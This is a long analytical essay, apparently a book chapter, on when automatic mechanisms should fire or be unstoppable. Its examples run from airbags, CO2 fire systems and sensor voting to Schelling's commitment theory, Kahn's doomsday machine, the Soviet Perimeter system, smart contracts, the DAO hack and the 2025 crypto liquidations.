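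The overall ratio of people saved to people killed was 95 to one, but it differed greatly between the seats. Driver airbags saved about 250 drivers for each driver they killed. Passenger airbags saved 5,117 people and killed 196, a ratio of 26 to one, and 183 of the dead were children. Kahane shows that the original bags increased the overall risk of dying for children up to about the age of ten. In cars with those bags, the bag itself caused 146 of the 351 deaths of children under 13 in frontal crashes, and 27 of the 42 deaths of infants. Among drivers, it caused about a quarter of 1 per cent of deaths.

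The threshold rule explains why one setting could not suit everybody. An unbelted adult in a severe crash may die if the bag fails to fire, so it should inflate even on fairly weak evidence of a crash. If an infant's head is almost against the cover in a mild crash, the bag may kill the infant, while leaving it folded would do almost no harm, so it should practically never inflate. The sensors correctly detected these crashes by measuring the car's deceleration, but they could not detect who was sitting in front of the bag.

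Braking before a crash could also move a child close to the air bag. *Air Bag Crash Investigations*, by Kindelberger, Chidester and Ferguson, covers 114 children who were killed by passenger air bags and were not in rear-facing seats. In 95 cases, the driver had braked before the impact and the child had slid towards the dashboard. Most of the children wore no belt or wore it incorrectly. A designer who assumed that passengers would be sitting upright at impact would have been wrong about these children in the kind of event the bag was built for.

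### Whether anyone foresaw the deaths

NHTSA's short history of the problem, *Special Crash Investigations*, describes the deaths as unintended consequences of regulation, but they had been foreseen. According to Kahane, laboratory simulations in the 1970s had confirmed that a bag could harm somebody very close to it. Researchers published a paper about children out of position in 1972 and another about a standing child in 1974. In a 1980 progress report, NHTSA weighed this risk against the expected benefits and concluded that airbags would, on balance, give small children "substantial crash protection".

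The forecasts for infants were less optimistic. In 1991, when passenger airbags were just becoming common, NHTSA warned parents never to put a rear-facing seat in front of one. It later required warning labels in new cars. The first confirmed death of an infant in such a seat came in July 1995, and another 28 followed. People had predicted these accidents almost exactly, but had relied on parents to read a label.

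The forecast for older children was wrong. As late as May 1995, a NHTSA press release described airbags as excellent extra protection for most children. By the end of that year, investigators had identified ten deaths among children aged four to nine, and crash statistics showed that airbags were raising children's overall risk. Researchers had known how an airbag could kill a child, but regulators had misjudged how the deaths would compare with the lives saved. In the Soyuz accident of 1966, by contrast, apparently nobody had foreseen the fatal sequence.

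The regulators have a partial defence. Hardly anyone outside a small General Motors programme had driven a car with an airbag before the mid-1980s, so the regulators had little experience on which to base their forecasts. They were also right that airbags would save more people than they killed. But to show that the deaths were necessary to save the others, the regulators would have had to compare the original bags with the best alternative bag, as well as with no bag.

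NHTSA's *The Safety Problem* reports that, as of November 1996, airbags had saved an estimated 1,664 people, only 164 of them passengers, and had killed 31 children, 19 drivers and one adult passenger. NHTSA expected that if every car and light truck had such airbags and nothing else changed, passenger bags would save 714 people aged 13 or over each year and kill 128 children. A regulator who considered only the net number of lives saved would have kept the bags, though parents could hardly have accepted this.

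### Weaker bags

In March 1997, NHTSA allowed manufacturers to replace the barrier crash with a gentler test, in which a sled stops the car more gradually. This let them use less propellant, and some also changed the air bag's size or position. By the start of the 1999 model year, about 99 per cent of new vehicles had qualified under the gentler test. Average peak pressure was 13 per cent lower than before, and on the passenger side the pressure rose 18 per cent more slowly.

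NHTSA expected softer airbags to reduce the deaths that bags caused among children aged one to twelve by 44 per cent. It also expected deaths among unbelted adults to rise, possibly by as much as 16 per cent, because a heavy adult without a belt might push right through a softer bag.

Between 1998 and 2003, the original air bags killed 75 children in low-speed crashes and the bags certified under the new test killed 15, even though slightly more cars had the new ones. Kahane calculates that the death rate was 83 per cent lower with the new bags. Because he compared the two groups of cars over the same years, the campaign to move children to the back seat cannot explain much of that difference. He found no significant change in the risk of death among adults.

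Kahane found no significant change in drivers' deaths, but the figures are compatible with anything from a 5 per cent fall to a 4 per cent rise. Among 10,000 drivers' deaths, a 4 per cent rise would mean nearly 400 more. Judging by the rate for the original bags, the new ones spared about 70 children in those six years. The best estimate is still that drivers were no worse off, but a statistical test may miss a small harm to a large group even if it can detect a large benefit to a small group.

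Other measures kept children away from the airbag. According to NHTSA's history, the share of children up to the age of three riding in front, in a sample of crash records from three states, fell from 26 per cent in 1995 to 8 per cent in 2001. Among children aged eight to twelve, the share barely fell. From 2003, NHTSA phased in advanced bags, which do not inflate or inflate gently when a child is in the seat, or do not inflate when somebody is too close. Confirmed deaths from airbags fell from a peak of 52 in 1997 to one in 2008, and by then no child had died from a bag that met the advanced standard.

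### Bags that stayed folded

Airbags also fail to inflate when they should. In 2007, the *Kansas City Star* estimated from police records that 1,400 people had died between 2001 and 2006 in frontal crashes in which the bags did not inflate. In an internal analysis, NHTSA put the number at 576 and judged that a bag would have helped 360 of them.

Braver and colleagues found that the police records were unreliable. They compared some of them with the findings of trained crash investigators, and in 19 of 42 deaths for which the police had recorded no inflation, the airbag had inflated. Three engineers then reviewed 43 deaths in which the airbag had certainly not inflated. They would not have expected it to inflate in 25 of them, for example because the car had rolled over or slid underneath a lorry, but thought that it should have inflated in eleven and considered six borderline. Braver and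 colleagues scaled these results up to the whole country and estimated that the system may have failed in between 50 and 101 deaths a year from 1998 to 2006.

Over the same nine years, NHTSA confirmed 167 deaths from bags that did inflate, or about 19 a year. A working bag would not have saved everyone whose bag failed to inflate, and the estimate of their number is based on only 17 deaths. Even so, failures to inflate may well have led to more deaths in those years than inflation did. These failures are harder to notice, because when someone dies in a bad crash and the airbag did not inflate, the death seems to be due to the crash alone.

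Attempts to prevent harmful airbag deployments may have kept some airbags from deploying when they were needed. In some cars, the software briefly turns the airbag off after a minor bump, in case the bump has thrown the occupant forward. Braver and colleagues point out that this might prevent an injury in one crash and withhold a useful airbag in another. They could not tell which had happened because manufacturers keep the software secret. They also estimate that 829 people died in frontal crashes in seats where somebody had switched off or removed the airbag. Many of them would probably have died anyway, but the number is large compared with the 296 people whom airbags are known to have killed.

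### Carbon dioxide fire systems

Engineers could make airbags less dangerous without making them much less useful. This is harder with a fire system that floods a closed room with carbon dioxide, because the gas has to reach a lethal concentration to work. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant*, the gas works mainly by cooling the flames until they go out, and these systems use a concentration of at least 34 per cent. Anything above 17 per cent can make a person unconscious and kill them within a minute.

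Carbon dioxide leaves no residue and does not conduct electricity, so it suits fighting fires in ships' engine rooms, electrical equipment and metal works. One aluminium company's systems discharged about 600 times a year worldwide. Halon, which is safer for people at fire-fighting concentrations, was being phased out to protect the ozone layer. EPA studied the carbon dioxide accidents because it worried that people used to halon would not realise how dangerous the replacement was.

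EPA found records of 62 incidents involving carbon dioxide fire suppression systems up to the late 1990s, with 119 deaths and 152 injuries. Of these, 51 incidents, 72 deaths and 145 injuries dated from 1975 or later. An earlier review by Skaggs, in *Examining the Risks of Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant*, counted 146 deaths. Its pre-1975 death count is 43 higher than EPA's. A plane crash that followed a discharge of the cargo hold's system killed 43 people, so EPA apparently left that crash out.

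Both counts are incomplete, since nobody had to report such accidents and EPA left out discharges that hurt no one. Neither review estimates how many people the systems saved. Skaggs also mentions people who died in fires because somebody chose not to release the gas, knowing it would kill them. Those deaths are also missing from the count, and they show how a device can fail in a real emergency because it is too dangerous to use.

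Most of the accidents happened during maintenance, when there was no fire. On a US Navy supply ship, a man working on an overhead light lost his footing and stepped on the valve that released the gas. On another ship, the USS *Sumter*, sailors servicing a system had skipped three of the four preliminary steps on their instruction card. The designers had expected a fire, an alarm and people leaving, but maintenance workers are close to the equipment and, without a fire, have no reason to leave.

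EPA's comparison with Germany suggests that how people install and maintain a carbon dioxide system can matter more than whether it is automatic. Germany had many of these systems, and most released the gas automatically, even in occupied rooms. Yet EPA found a record of only one accident there that happened without a fire. It gave much of the credit to certified installers, strict enforcement and yearly inspections. International shipping rules prohibited automatic release in most cases, but ships had a disproportionate share of the accidents. The comparison is rough because nobody knew how many systems each group had.

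### The locked vault

OSHA's *Total Flooding Carbon Dioxide (CO2) Fire Extinguishing System*, a bulletin from the US workplace safety agency, describes a death in the vault of a securities firm in Manhattan. An employee was working late in a section that the security guard could not enter. The guard looked through a small window and apparently saw nobody, and security staff locked the vault at 7:10 p.m. The employee seems to have tried unsuccessfully to call for help on the telephone inside. About 25 minutes later, the employee pulled the fire alarm. The alarm sounded, and the vault immediately filled with carbon dioxide. Firefighters could not get in until someone from the firm opened the door, and by then the employee was dead.

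The designers had tried to prevent this kind of accident. The gas could flow only when the vault door was shut, and they had put the alarm handle inside the vault so that nobody could set off the system from outside while others were still in there. According to the firm, a person who discovered a fire would pull the handle, walk out and close the door, which would release the gas. The designers had assumed that a closed door meant an empty vault. If somebody was already locked in, pulling the handle released the gas at once, and no sign or label warned of this.

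OSHA recommended a control circuit in which the handle works only if the door is open when somebody pulls it, and the gas flows only after the door then closes. This removes the danger to a person who is locked in, but it also prevents a person trapped with a real fire from using the system.

### Alarm, delay, lock-out and odour

US workplace rules require these systems to sound an alarm and then wait long enough for people to leave. For ships' systems with more than 300 pounds of gas, the Coast Guard requires a delay of at least 20 seconds. Suppose that 9 per cent of alarms are real, as in the earlier example. If somebody is in the room, a system that releases the gas at every alarm will kill people in about ten false alarms for every real fire. Once the room is empty, releasing the gas by mistake means only a refill and some lost work, so under the threshold rule even a 9 per cent chance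 of a fire can justify a release. The alarm and the delay therefore let designers keep a sensitive trigger. These precautions help less in a large or complicated space, and once the gas starts to flow, the noise, the poor visibility and the gas itself make it hard to find the way out.

The American industry standard that EPA describes also requires a lock-out, which physically or electrically prevents a discharge while people unfamiliar with the system are in the room. A lock-out would protect a worker who steps on a valve. But the system can't put out a fire until somebody removes the lock-out, and people can forget to remove it.

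An appendix to the standard suggests adding an odour to the gas, which is invisible and has no smell that would give adequate warning. The odour does not affect the trigger, but it helps people who never heard an alarm. In Japan in 1993, trainers released carbon dioxide into an outdoor pit as an exercise, and people later walked into the pit without knowing the gas was there. In other accidents, the gas leaked into a neighbouring room. An odour can warn people about gas that leaks by a route no designer thought of, provided they know what the smell means and can still get out.

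### Two sensors out of three

Designers can also make a wrong firing less likely by having several sensors vote. In the common two-out-of-three arrangement, the mechanism fires when at least two of its three sensors register an emergency. Suppose that each sensor gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. There are three ways to choose the two sensors that are wrong, and each has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99. All three are wrong together with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01. The chance of a wrong firing is therefore

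3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or about 0.03 per cent. If each sensor also misses 1 per cent of real emergencies, the same calculation gives the chance of a failure to fire.

| The mechanism fires when | Wrong firing | Failure to fire |
|---|---|---|
| its only sensor registers an emergency | 1% | 1% |
| any one of three sensors does | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| at least two of three do | 0.03% | 0.03% |
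| all three do | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

Voting reduces both errors by a factor of more than 30 because three sensors provide more information than one. Designers must still trade one error against the other when they choose how many of the three sensors must agree.

In the base-rate example, only 9 per cent of a single device's alarms were real. If three such devices vote, and their errors are independent, a million checks produce about 100 correct alarms and three false ones, so about 97 per cent of the alarms are real.

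This calculation holds only if the sensors make their mistakes independently. Suppose that in one check in 1,000, the same condition misleads all three sensors, making the vote unanimous but wrong. The overall chance of a wrong firing is then about 0.1 per cent from the shared cause plus 0.03 per cent from separate errors, more than four times the calculated figure. Using five sensors and a majority vote would reduce the separate errors to about 0.001 per cent, but adding sensors would not reduce the 0.1 per cent from the shared cause.

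This is common-cause failure, which also stopped both of Ariane 5's reference units. Unanticipated cases are especially likely to produce it, because identical sensors are built on the same assumption about what a reading means. Three accelerometers in the Toyota would all have correctly registered a crash, and three switches on the vault door would all have correctly registered that it was shut. No sensor would have been outvoted, because none would have been faulty. The agreement could even do harm if it led engineers to treat a unanimous reading as proof that the mechanism should act.

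Sensors that measure different things offer better protection. An accelerometer can signal that an airbag should inflate while a scale in the seat signals that it should not, because a child's weight does not depend on how hard the car is braking. But the designers must first realise that weight is relevant, and the scale introduces new errors. A small adult may weigh little more than a large child, and if the system mistakes the adult for a child, the bag may not inflate in a crash where the adult needs it.

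## Mechanisms made unstoppable on purpose

Some designers deliberately make a mechanism unstoppable because people will act differently from the start if they know that nobody can call it off. Airbags are also impossible to stop, but their designers accept this only because the bag has to fill within a few hundredths of a second.

### The power to bind oneself

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a bargainer can gain by making some of his own options worse. One of his examples is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The seller knows this, so she will not believe him if he says he won't go above $16,000. But the buyer can first make a legally binding bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. Once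 the seller has seen the bet, her choice is between $16,000 and no sale.

Threats of mutual harm have a similar problem, because carrying one out after it has failed hurts both sides and no longer prevents anything. An opponent who understands this will ignore the threat unless the person making it can no longer back down. Schelling suggests that a person who visibly carries explosives may be safer from assault if any attack will set the explosives off and the carrier cannot stop it. The attacker then has the last chance to prevent a disaster, and if the threat deters the attack, the explosives never go off.

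Some of Schelling's examples are purely protective. Some trucks carry signs stating that the driver does not control the alarm or the locks. Banks fit their vaults with time locks, so a robber gains nothing by threatening a manager who cannot open the vault before morning.

Promises can also depend on giving up freedom. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges because a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow. Schelling gives the grimmer example of a kidnapper who would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. Both would be better off if the victim could make a binding promise of silence, but usually the victim can't.

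Commitment value is the benefit gained because others know that a mechanism cannot be stopped, apart from whatever the mechanism achieves when it fires. An airbag has no commitment value, because a collision does not depend on what anybody knows about airbags. A secret mechanism has none either, so Holbrook's hidden spring gun could not deter the tulip thieves. Sir John Shelley claimed to have deterred poachers with a warning board and no gun. A bluff like Shelley's is safer than a real commitment, but it stops working once somebody tests it.

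### Why a wise government may want its hands tied

Schauer's defence of rigid rules assumed that officials sometimes make bad exceptions. Kydland and Prescott's argument for rules, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), applies even if officials are well informed, share the public's aims and choose the best action every time.

Suppose a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, but would pay for dams and levees if houses were already there. People who know this will build, and the government will then protect them, because that is the best choice once the houses exist. If the government were unable to help, rational people would build elsewhere. Patents address a similar problem. Once somebody has invented a drug, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it, but a government that always allowed copying would soon have fewer inventions.

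Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. In the model they use, unemployment falls below its normal level only when prices rise faster than people expected:

u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x)

Here u is unemployment, u* is its normal level, x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expect, and λ is a positive constant. In an invented example, λ is 0.5, so each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point, and the government tries to minimise a social cost of x² + 16u.

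If people expect no inflation, the government can raise it to 4 per cent. This does 16 units of harm but lowers unemployment by two points, which prevents 32. People can work this out, so they come to expect 4 per cent, and unemployment returns to normal. The government now has no reason to bring inflation down, because cutting it to zero would prevent 16 units of harm but add two points of unemployment, which would do 32. A government that had no choice but to keep prices stable would have had the same unemployment and no inflation.

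The example seriously challenges the view that a person should always judge the case at hand. The government judges every case correctly, but its judgement causes the problem because other people can predict it.

The argument stops short of making rules irrevocable. Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules that would be slow and difficult to change "in all but emergency situations", and suggested that Congress could pass tax and monetary rules that took effect only after two years. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a rule can also contain different responses to different circumstances, provided that policymakers fix them in advance. An emergency exception is harder to fit into the theory, since somebody must decide what counts as an emergency, and owners of flooded houses will say that a flood does.

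### How commitments go wrong

Schelling describes several ways binding oneself can backfire. If two people bargain by letter, and each signs a final offer before the other's arrives, they have committed themselves to incompatible positions and neither can give way. After a threat has failed, both sides want to escape it but may not find a way. A commitment can also be weaker than it looks. The seller of the house could offer the third person in the bet a small sum to release the buyer. Schelling notes that bets with many people would be safer, because the seller would have to find and persuade them all.

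To make a threat credible, Schelling advises leaving as little room as possible for judgement, because both sides will look for a way out when the threat has to be acted on, and an opponent who can see a loophole beforehand will not believe it. The trigger therefore has to be something everybody can observe, which may mean carrying a weapon instead of using one, or being near a crime instead of committing it.

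These triggers are proxies for the condition the designer cares about, as the gyroscope angle was on the Soyuz, and they can fail in the same way. For example, a trigger based on being near a crime can catch an innocent person. A designer who wants the mechanism to serve as a commitment has a reason to choose a cruder trigger than a designer who only wants it to fire in the right cases.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

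Nuclear deterrence is an extreme test of the argument. A country that has just suffered a nuclear attack may have nothing to gain by killing millions of people in return, so an attacker might expect its leaders not to retaliate. If retaliation were automatic, the attacker could not rely on their restraint.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked largely for the US Air Force, took the idea to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a computer connected to sensors all over the United States and to a device that could destroy the Earth. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, the computer would set off the device, and nobody could stop it. Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) explains that Kahn was responding to the orthodox view of the time, which treated nuclear war as instant,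 total and unstoppable. He thought that view absurd and used the machine to show what putting it into practice would mean.

According to the Hudson Institute, which Kahn helped to found, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine is frightening and inexorable. Kahn also accepted that it would maximize the chance of deterrence working and minimize accidents and miscalculations. The claim about accidents and miscalculations is doubtful, because the machine would have hundreds of sensors and no human check.

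Kahn still called the machine "totally unsatisfactory". In a passage reproduced in QuoteWise's *Herman Kahn*, he objected that one must consider what happens if deterrence fails, and that the machine would then kill too many people, too automatically. Letting leaders control it would not make it acceptable. He doubted that the United States or NATO would spend billions to give a few individuals such power over the whole world.

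Two of the qualities on Kahn's list, inexorability and controllability, conflict. The more easily leaders can call off a retaliation, the less inexorable it is, so no deterrent can fully have both. Kahn was willing to give up some deterrence for control.

### A break-even rate for wrong firings

A simple calculation shows what an automatic deterrent has to achieve. Suppose that a country faces a 1 per cent chance of nuclear attack each year, and that automatic retaliation would cut this to 0.2 per cent. Let w be the yearly chance that the mechanism fires when there has been no attack, and suppose for now that a wrong firing and an attack do the same harm, H. The expected yearly loss is 0.01 × H without the mechanism and (0.002 + w) × H with it. The mechanism is worth having only if

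0.002 + w < 0.01

which means that w must be below 0.008. Wrong firings must therefore stay below 0.8 per cent a year, or one every 125 years on average.

Hardly anyone could show that a mechanism met this standard. By the 3/n rule, the country would need about 375 years without a wrong firing to be 95 per cent confident that it did. The two attack rates would also be guesses, and a government that wanted the machine could easily choose ones that justified it.

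The assumption of equal harms also favours the doomsday machine. Suppose that any firing, right or wrong, is K times as bad as an attack on a country that has no such machine. The condition becomes

K × (0.002 + w) < 0.01

If K is 2, the machine is worth having only if wrong firings stay below 0.3 per cent a year. If K is 5 or more, it is not worth having even if it never fires wrongly, because the few attacks it fails to deter do at least as much harm as all the attacks it was supposed to prevent. This is roughly Kahn's objection. He was prepared to assume that wrong firings would be very rare, but K was enormous.

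Kahn spent much of his career arguing that the number of survivors of a nuclear war would depend on what leaders did during it. He disagreed with the view, which a defender of automatic retaliation might offer in reply, that any nuclear attack would lead to all-out war anyway, so K is close to 1. If Kahn was right, a machine that takes away leaders' choices adds to the harm even when it fires correctly.

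### Retaliation that is only likely

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives a reason not to make retaliation certain. He shows that a threat can work even if there is only a modest chance that its maker will carry it out.

Let each side gain 1 if it gets its way and 0 if it gives way, and suppose that carrying out the threat would cost each of them 99. These figures are invented, but the formulas are Schelling's. If the threatener will carry out the threat with probability π, an opponent who defies it can expect

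(1 − π) × 1 − π × 99

This is negative whenever π is above 1 per cent, so even a 2 per cent chance of retaliation should make the opponent give way.

Now suppose the threat may go off by accident before the opponent can comply, as a guard dog may bite someone who is not trespassing. Schelling assumes this risk is proportional to π. If it is one-twentieth of π, a threat certain to follow defiance has a 5 per cent chance of going off by accident. Its maker can expect 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 99, or about −4, much worse than the 0 from making no threat. With π at 2 per cent, the chance of an accident is 0.1 per cent, and the expected result is about +0.9.

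Schelling also considers threats that fail because the message never arrives or because the opponent is one of the few people no threat would deter. Both possibilities are another reason to prefer the smallest threat that will work. The announcement of his 2005 Nobel prize in economics, as quoted by Indiana University, credited him with showing that uncertain retaliation is "more credible and more efficient" than certain retaliation.

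The result depends on the opponent knowing the odds and responding sensibly, and on accidents becoming rarer as retaliation becomes less certain. A fault that bypassed the lottery and fired the weapons directly would be just as dangerous as before.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, the closest publicly known system to an automatic deterrent. Most of the information about it comes from former Soviet officers and officials, including Valery Yarynich, who had worked on it. The American journalist David Hoffman drew on Yarynich's account in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

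Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could destroy Moscow within minutes and kill everyone with authority to order a response. The Perimeter system would have allowed the rest of the country's missiles to be launched in response. It used command rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. These would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. In a test in November 1984, a command rocket sent an order to an intercontinental missile, which then took off. The system went on duty in early 1985.

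Yarynich and Hoffman report that designers considered a fully automatic version, but the Soviet leadership rejected it. The designers instead built a version with a small crew of duty officers in a deep bunker. The officers would launch the command rockets only if the leadership had activated the system during a crisis, communications with the leadership were dead, and instruments measuring light, radiation and ground shocks had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

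It is less clear how much this left the officers to decide. They would have had the same instruments as the machine and nobody to ask, and they had trained to follow the procedure. They might still have hesitated, much as another duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, declined in 1983 to believe a computer's warning of American missiles. A few former officials have described Perimeter as more automatic than this, but outsiders cannot check their accounts. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

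The last two conditions were also less independent than they appear. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, from an accident or a terrorist's bomb, could have both set off the instruments and cut the lines to the leadership. The only remaining safeguard would have been that leaders had to activate the system beforehand, and they were most likely to do so when they already expected an American attack.

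The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and the American public learned of it only in 1993. As far as anyone knows, it therefore had almost no commitment value during the Cold War, since the people it might have deterred did not know it existed. Yarynich thought it had another benefit. A leader who received an uncertain warning of attack could activate Perimeter and wait, rather than launch at once for fear of losing the chance, because retaliation would still be possible if the warning proved true. On this view, the system's main value was that it kept the leader's options open, which did not require anyone in Washington to know about it.

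### Agreements written as code

Rival governments have no court above them that can enforce a promise. Private traders sometimes have the same problem because their courts are corrupt, slow, expensive or in another country. Werbach and Cornell (2017), in *Contracts Ex Machina*, trace the problem to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that the first person to keep their side of a bargain has no assurance that the second will follow unless some power can compel the second to do so.

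Smart contracts are agreements written as code and carried out automatically on a blockchain, a record of transactions copied across many computers so that no single person can alter it. A buyer might lock up a payment in a program that releases it to the seller as soon as a tracking device registers the goods at a warehouse. The seller no longer has to trust the buyer to pay, and the buyer cannot take the money back. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (2017) treats the vending machine as a simple ancestor, and compares the parties to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. It calls a smart contract "strong" if changing or revoking it would cost so much that a court could not sensibly do so.

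In *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, Levy (2017) grants that there are good reasons to avoid courts. Large organisations tend to do better in them than individuals, and many poor people cannot afford to go to court. An agreement that carries itself out might help such people get what others owe them, though it would presumably also help their landlords and lenders collect from them.

*Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility*, by the legal scholar Jeremy Sklaroff, argues that smart contracts give up two kinds of flexibility that make ordinary contracts cheaper. One is vague language. A supplier may promise "commercially reasonable" efforts because neither side can list everything the supplier might have to do. If they later disagree, a court can decide what the phrase required in the circumstances. Hart's lawmakers did the same when they required "safe systems of work". Code needs an exact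 condition from the start, so the parties must either pay to think through many more cases or accept whatever happens in the ones they miss.

The other kind is the choice not to enforce. Many people sign strict terms without intending to insist on them. A landlord may let a reliable tenant pay a week late, for example, because keeping the tenant is worth more than getting the rent on time. Levy describes a smart lock that shuts tenants out automatically when a lease ends. A lock that did the same after a missed payment would leave no room for leniency. She also cites interviews, published by the sociologist Stewart Macaulay in 1963, showing that businessmen left a surprising amount of their dealings vague or unresolved.

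Sklaroff attributes the inflexibility to the technology. In his summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he explains that the computers on a blockchain could settle a vague term only if someone sent them a great deal of information about the parties and their industry, and users pay a fee for everything they send. The parties are also often anonymous, so they cannot rely on a shared history. He expects firms to keep conventional contracts for most of their relationship and to use code for the parts they can define completely.

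He slightly overstates the problem when he says that unplanned changes are impossible. A creditor who has received an automatic penalty can usually send the money back. But this depends on the creditor's goodwill, and a refund does not help a family that has already spent the night locked out of their flat. The loss of flexibility also matters less between strangers who will never deal with each other again, who have the most to gain from a contract that needs no trust.

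Werbach and Cornell argue that contract law exists mainly to deal with grievances after something has gone wrong, while a smart contract is meant to ensure that nothing can. If the code does something that neither side intended, or one side signed under duress, the injured party will still want a remedy and will look for someone who can provide it.

### The DAO

The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Investors put in ether, Ethereum's currency, and received tokens that let them vote on what to fund. According to Gerard's *The DAO*, the fund raised more than $150 million from about 11,000 investors after its launch on 30 April 2016, and it held 14 per cent of all ether. Its website advertised "the steadfast iron will of unstoppable code".

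An investor could leave by calling a function named "split", which moved the investor's share into a new fund. The code reproduced in WithSecure Labs (2016) paid out the share first and reset the investor's balance to zero only at the end. The attacker made each payment trigger another call to "split" before the first call had finished. The balance was still unchanged, so the code paid again. Someone entitled to 100 ether who repeated this 20 times within one transaction could take 2,000.

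The DAO's code assumed that a positive balance meant the fund still owed money. This was true once a call had run from beginning to end, but could be false in the middle of one. A programmer had publicly described this type of flaw on 9 June. Three days later Stephen Tual, of the company behind the project, announced that no DAO funds were at risk. On 17 June an attacker began to drain the fund and took 3.6 million ether, worth about $50 million. Nobody could repair the code in time, because any change needed the investors' agreement, which took two weeks.

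One of the fund's own rules limited the damage, because the stolen ether had gone into a new fund and nobody could withdraw money from a new fund for 28 days. On the day of the attack, Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, told users in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that the attacker would have to wait about another 27 days to withdraw the ether. The delay was a form of reversibility, which the slogan left out.

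Developers first proposed a mild remedy in which miners, the computers that process transactions, would reject any transaction that took ether out of the DAO or the funds split from it. *Security Alert* (Lange, 2016) then reported that an attacker could use this remedy to make miners carry out large computations without paying them the usual fee, which would slow the network for everyone. The developers abandoned the remedy.

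The alternative was a "hard fork", a change to Ethereum's rules that would move the money directly. *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) describes new software that would transfer all the ether in the DAO and its offshoots to a refund contract, which would pay investors one ether for every 100 tokens. An online vote would decide whether the most widely used version of Ethereum's software adopted the change by default.

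The fork took place on 20 July. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that it moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85 per cent of miners adopted it. The fork moved more ether than had been stolen because friendly programmers had used the same flaw to remove much of the remaining ether before another thief could.

Bitcoin Magazine estimated that between 20 and 40 per cent of the community objected, and reported their fear that one rescue would make the next easier and that courts and governments would start to demand changes too. Some also argued that the attacker had only done what the code allowed, so there had been no theft. If a contract's purpose is whatever its code does, it can never trigger wrongly. But the investors had paid to fund projects, and very few of them would have done so if the code had come with an accurate description of "split".

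Objectors also complained that some of the fork's influential supporters had their own money in the DAO (Fortune, 2016). They kept the old blockchain running under the name Ethereum Classic and published a declaration of independence (Ethereum Classic, 2016). At first, no major exchange listed their coins, though about 15 per cent of miners had stayed, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ethereum Blockchain Forks to Return Stolen Funds*. By September the coins were worth $119 million in total, and the thief still held around $7 million of them, according to Fortune.

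The bet made by Schelling's house buyer was only as firm as the third person's refusal to release him from it. The DAO's investors had in effect made their commitment to thousands of miners, who were much harder to persuade than one person, but most of them agreed to an exception when a seventh of the currency was at stake. The opponents were right that this made every later contract on Ethereum a less credible commitment, since people could now expect a large enough majority to consider another exception. But their fear of frequent rescues has proved exaggerated. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed code on which hundreds of digital wallets depended, freezing about 500,000 ether, and a proposal to restore it failed. People with smaller losses have even less chance of a fork, so for them the code is about as irrevocable as it was said to be.

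### The liquidations of October 2025

Automatic liquidation applies the same mechanism to ordinary lending. A trader pledges cryptocurrency as collateral for a loan, and software sells it at once if its value falls too close to the debt. Lenders offer better terms because they know that borrowers cannot negotiate their way out of the sale.

On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices collapsed within hours. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of forced liquidations in a day, the most on record. Much of this was the software working as designed, since prices really had fallen.

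USDe, a token designed to stay at one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, while staying close to a dollar on some other markets. Binance valued its customers' collateral at the price on its own exchange. If a trader had borrowed $80 against 100 of these tokens, the collateral was worth about $100 elsewhere, but Binance's software valued it at $65 and sold it. The price on one exchange had been a good measure of the token's value as long as traders could move money between exchanges fast enough to keep the prices together, which they could not do that evening.

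Binance said the token's fall came after the worst of the general crash and so had not caused it. It paid affected customers about $283 million and changed its pricing formula. It could do this because it is a company with money and a reputation to protect, but a lending program on a blockchain may have no such company behind it.

Aave, a large lending program of that kind, had in effect fixed the token's value at about a dollar, so the brief fall on Binance did not trigger unnecessary liquidations on Aave. Critics had pointed out that if the token ever really collapsed, the same setting would keep the software from selling the collateral as it became worthless. Aave had accepted a greater risk of missing a necessary liquidation in order to reduce the risk of an unnecessary one.

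### When a commitment is worth having

A bank's time lock is a good example of a commitment worth having. A clock triggers it, and clocks are seldom far off. The bank can post a sign to warn robbers about it. If something unforeseen happens, the bank usually only has to wait until morning for its money, though the delay could be dangerous for someone locked inside.

Accuracy matters because wrong firings cancel the benefit, as in the break-even example. The trigger also has to depend on something the other side controls. A threat may persuade a government not to attack, but it cannot stop a radar from failing or the power from going out. A mechanism triggered by such failures punishes people for events they could not prevent.

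The other side has to know about the mechanism early enough to change course, and has to believe that it is real. Making a secret mechanism unstoppable brings no benefit and leaves the full risk of wrong firings, so its owners might as well keep a way to stop it. Publicity also carries a risk, because thieves can study public code too, and the DAO's thief evidently studied it more closely than its investors did.

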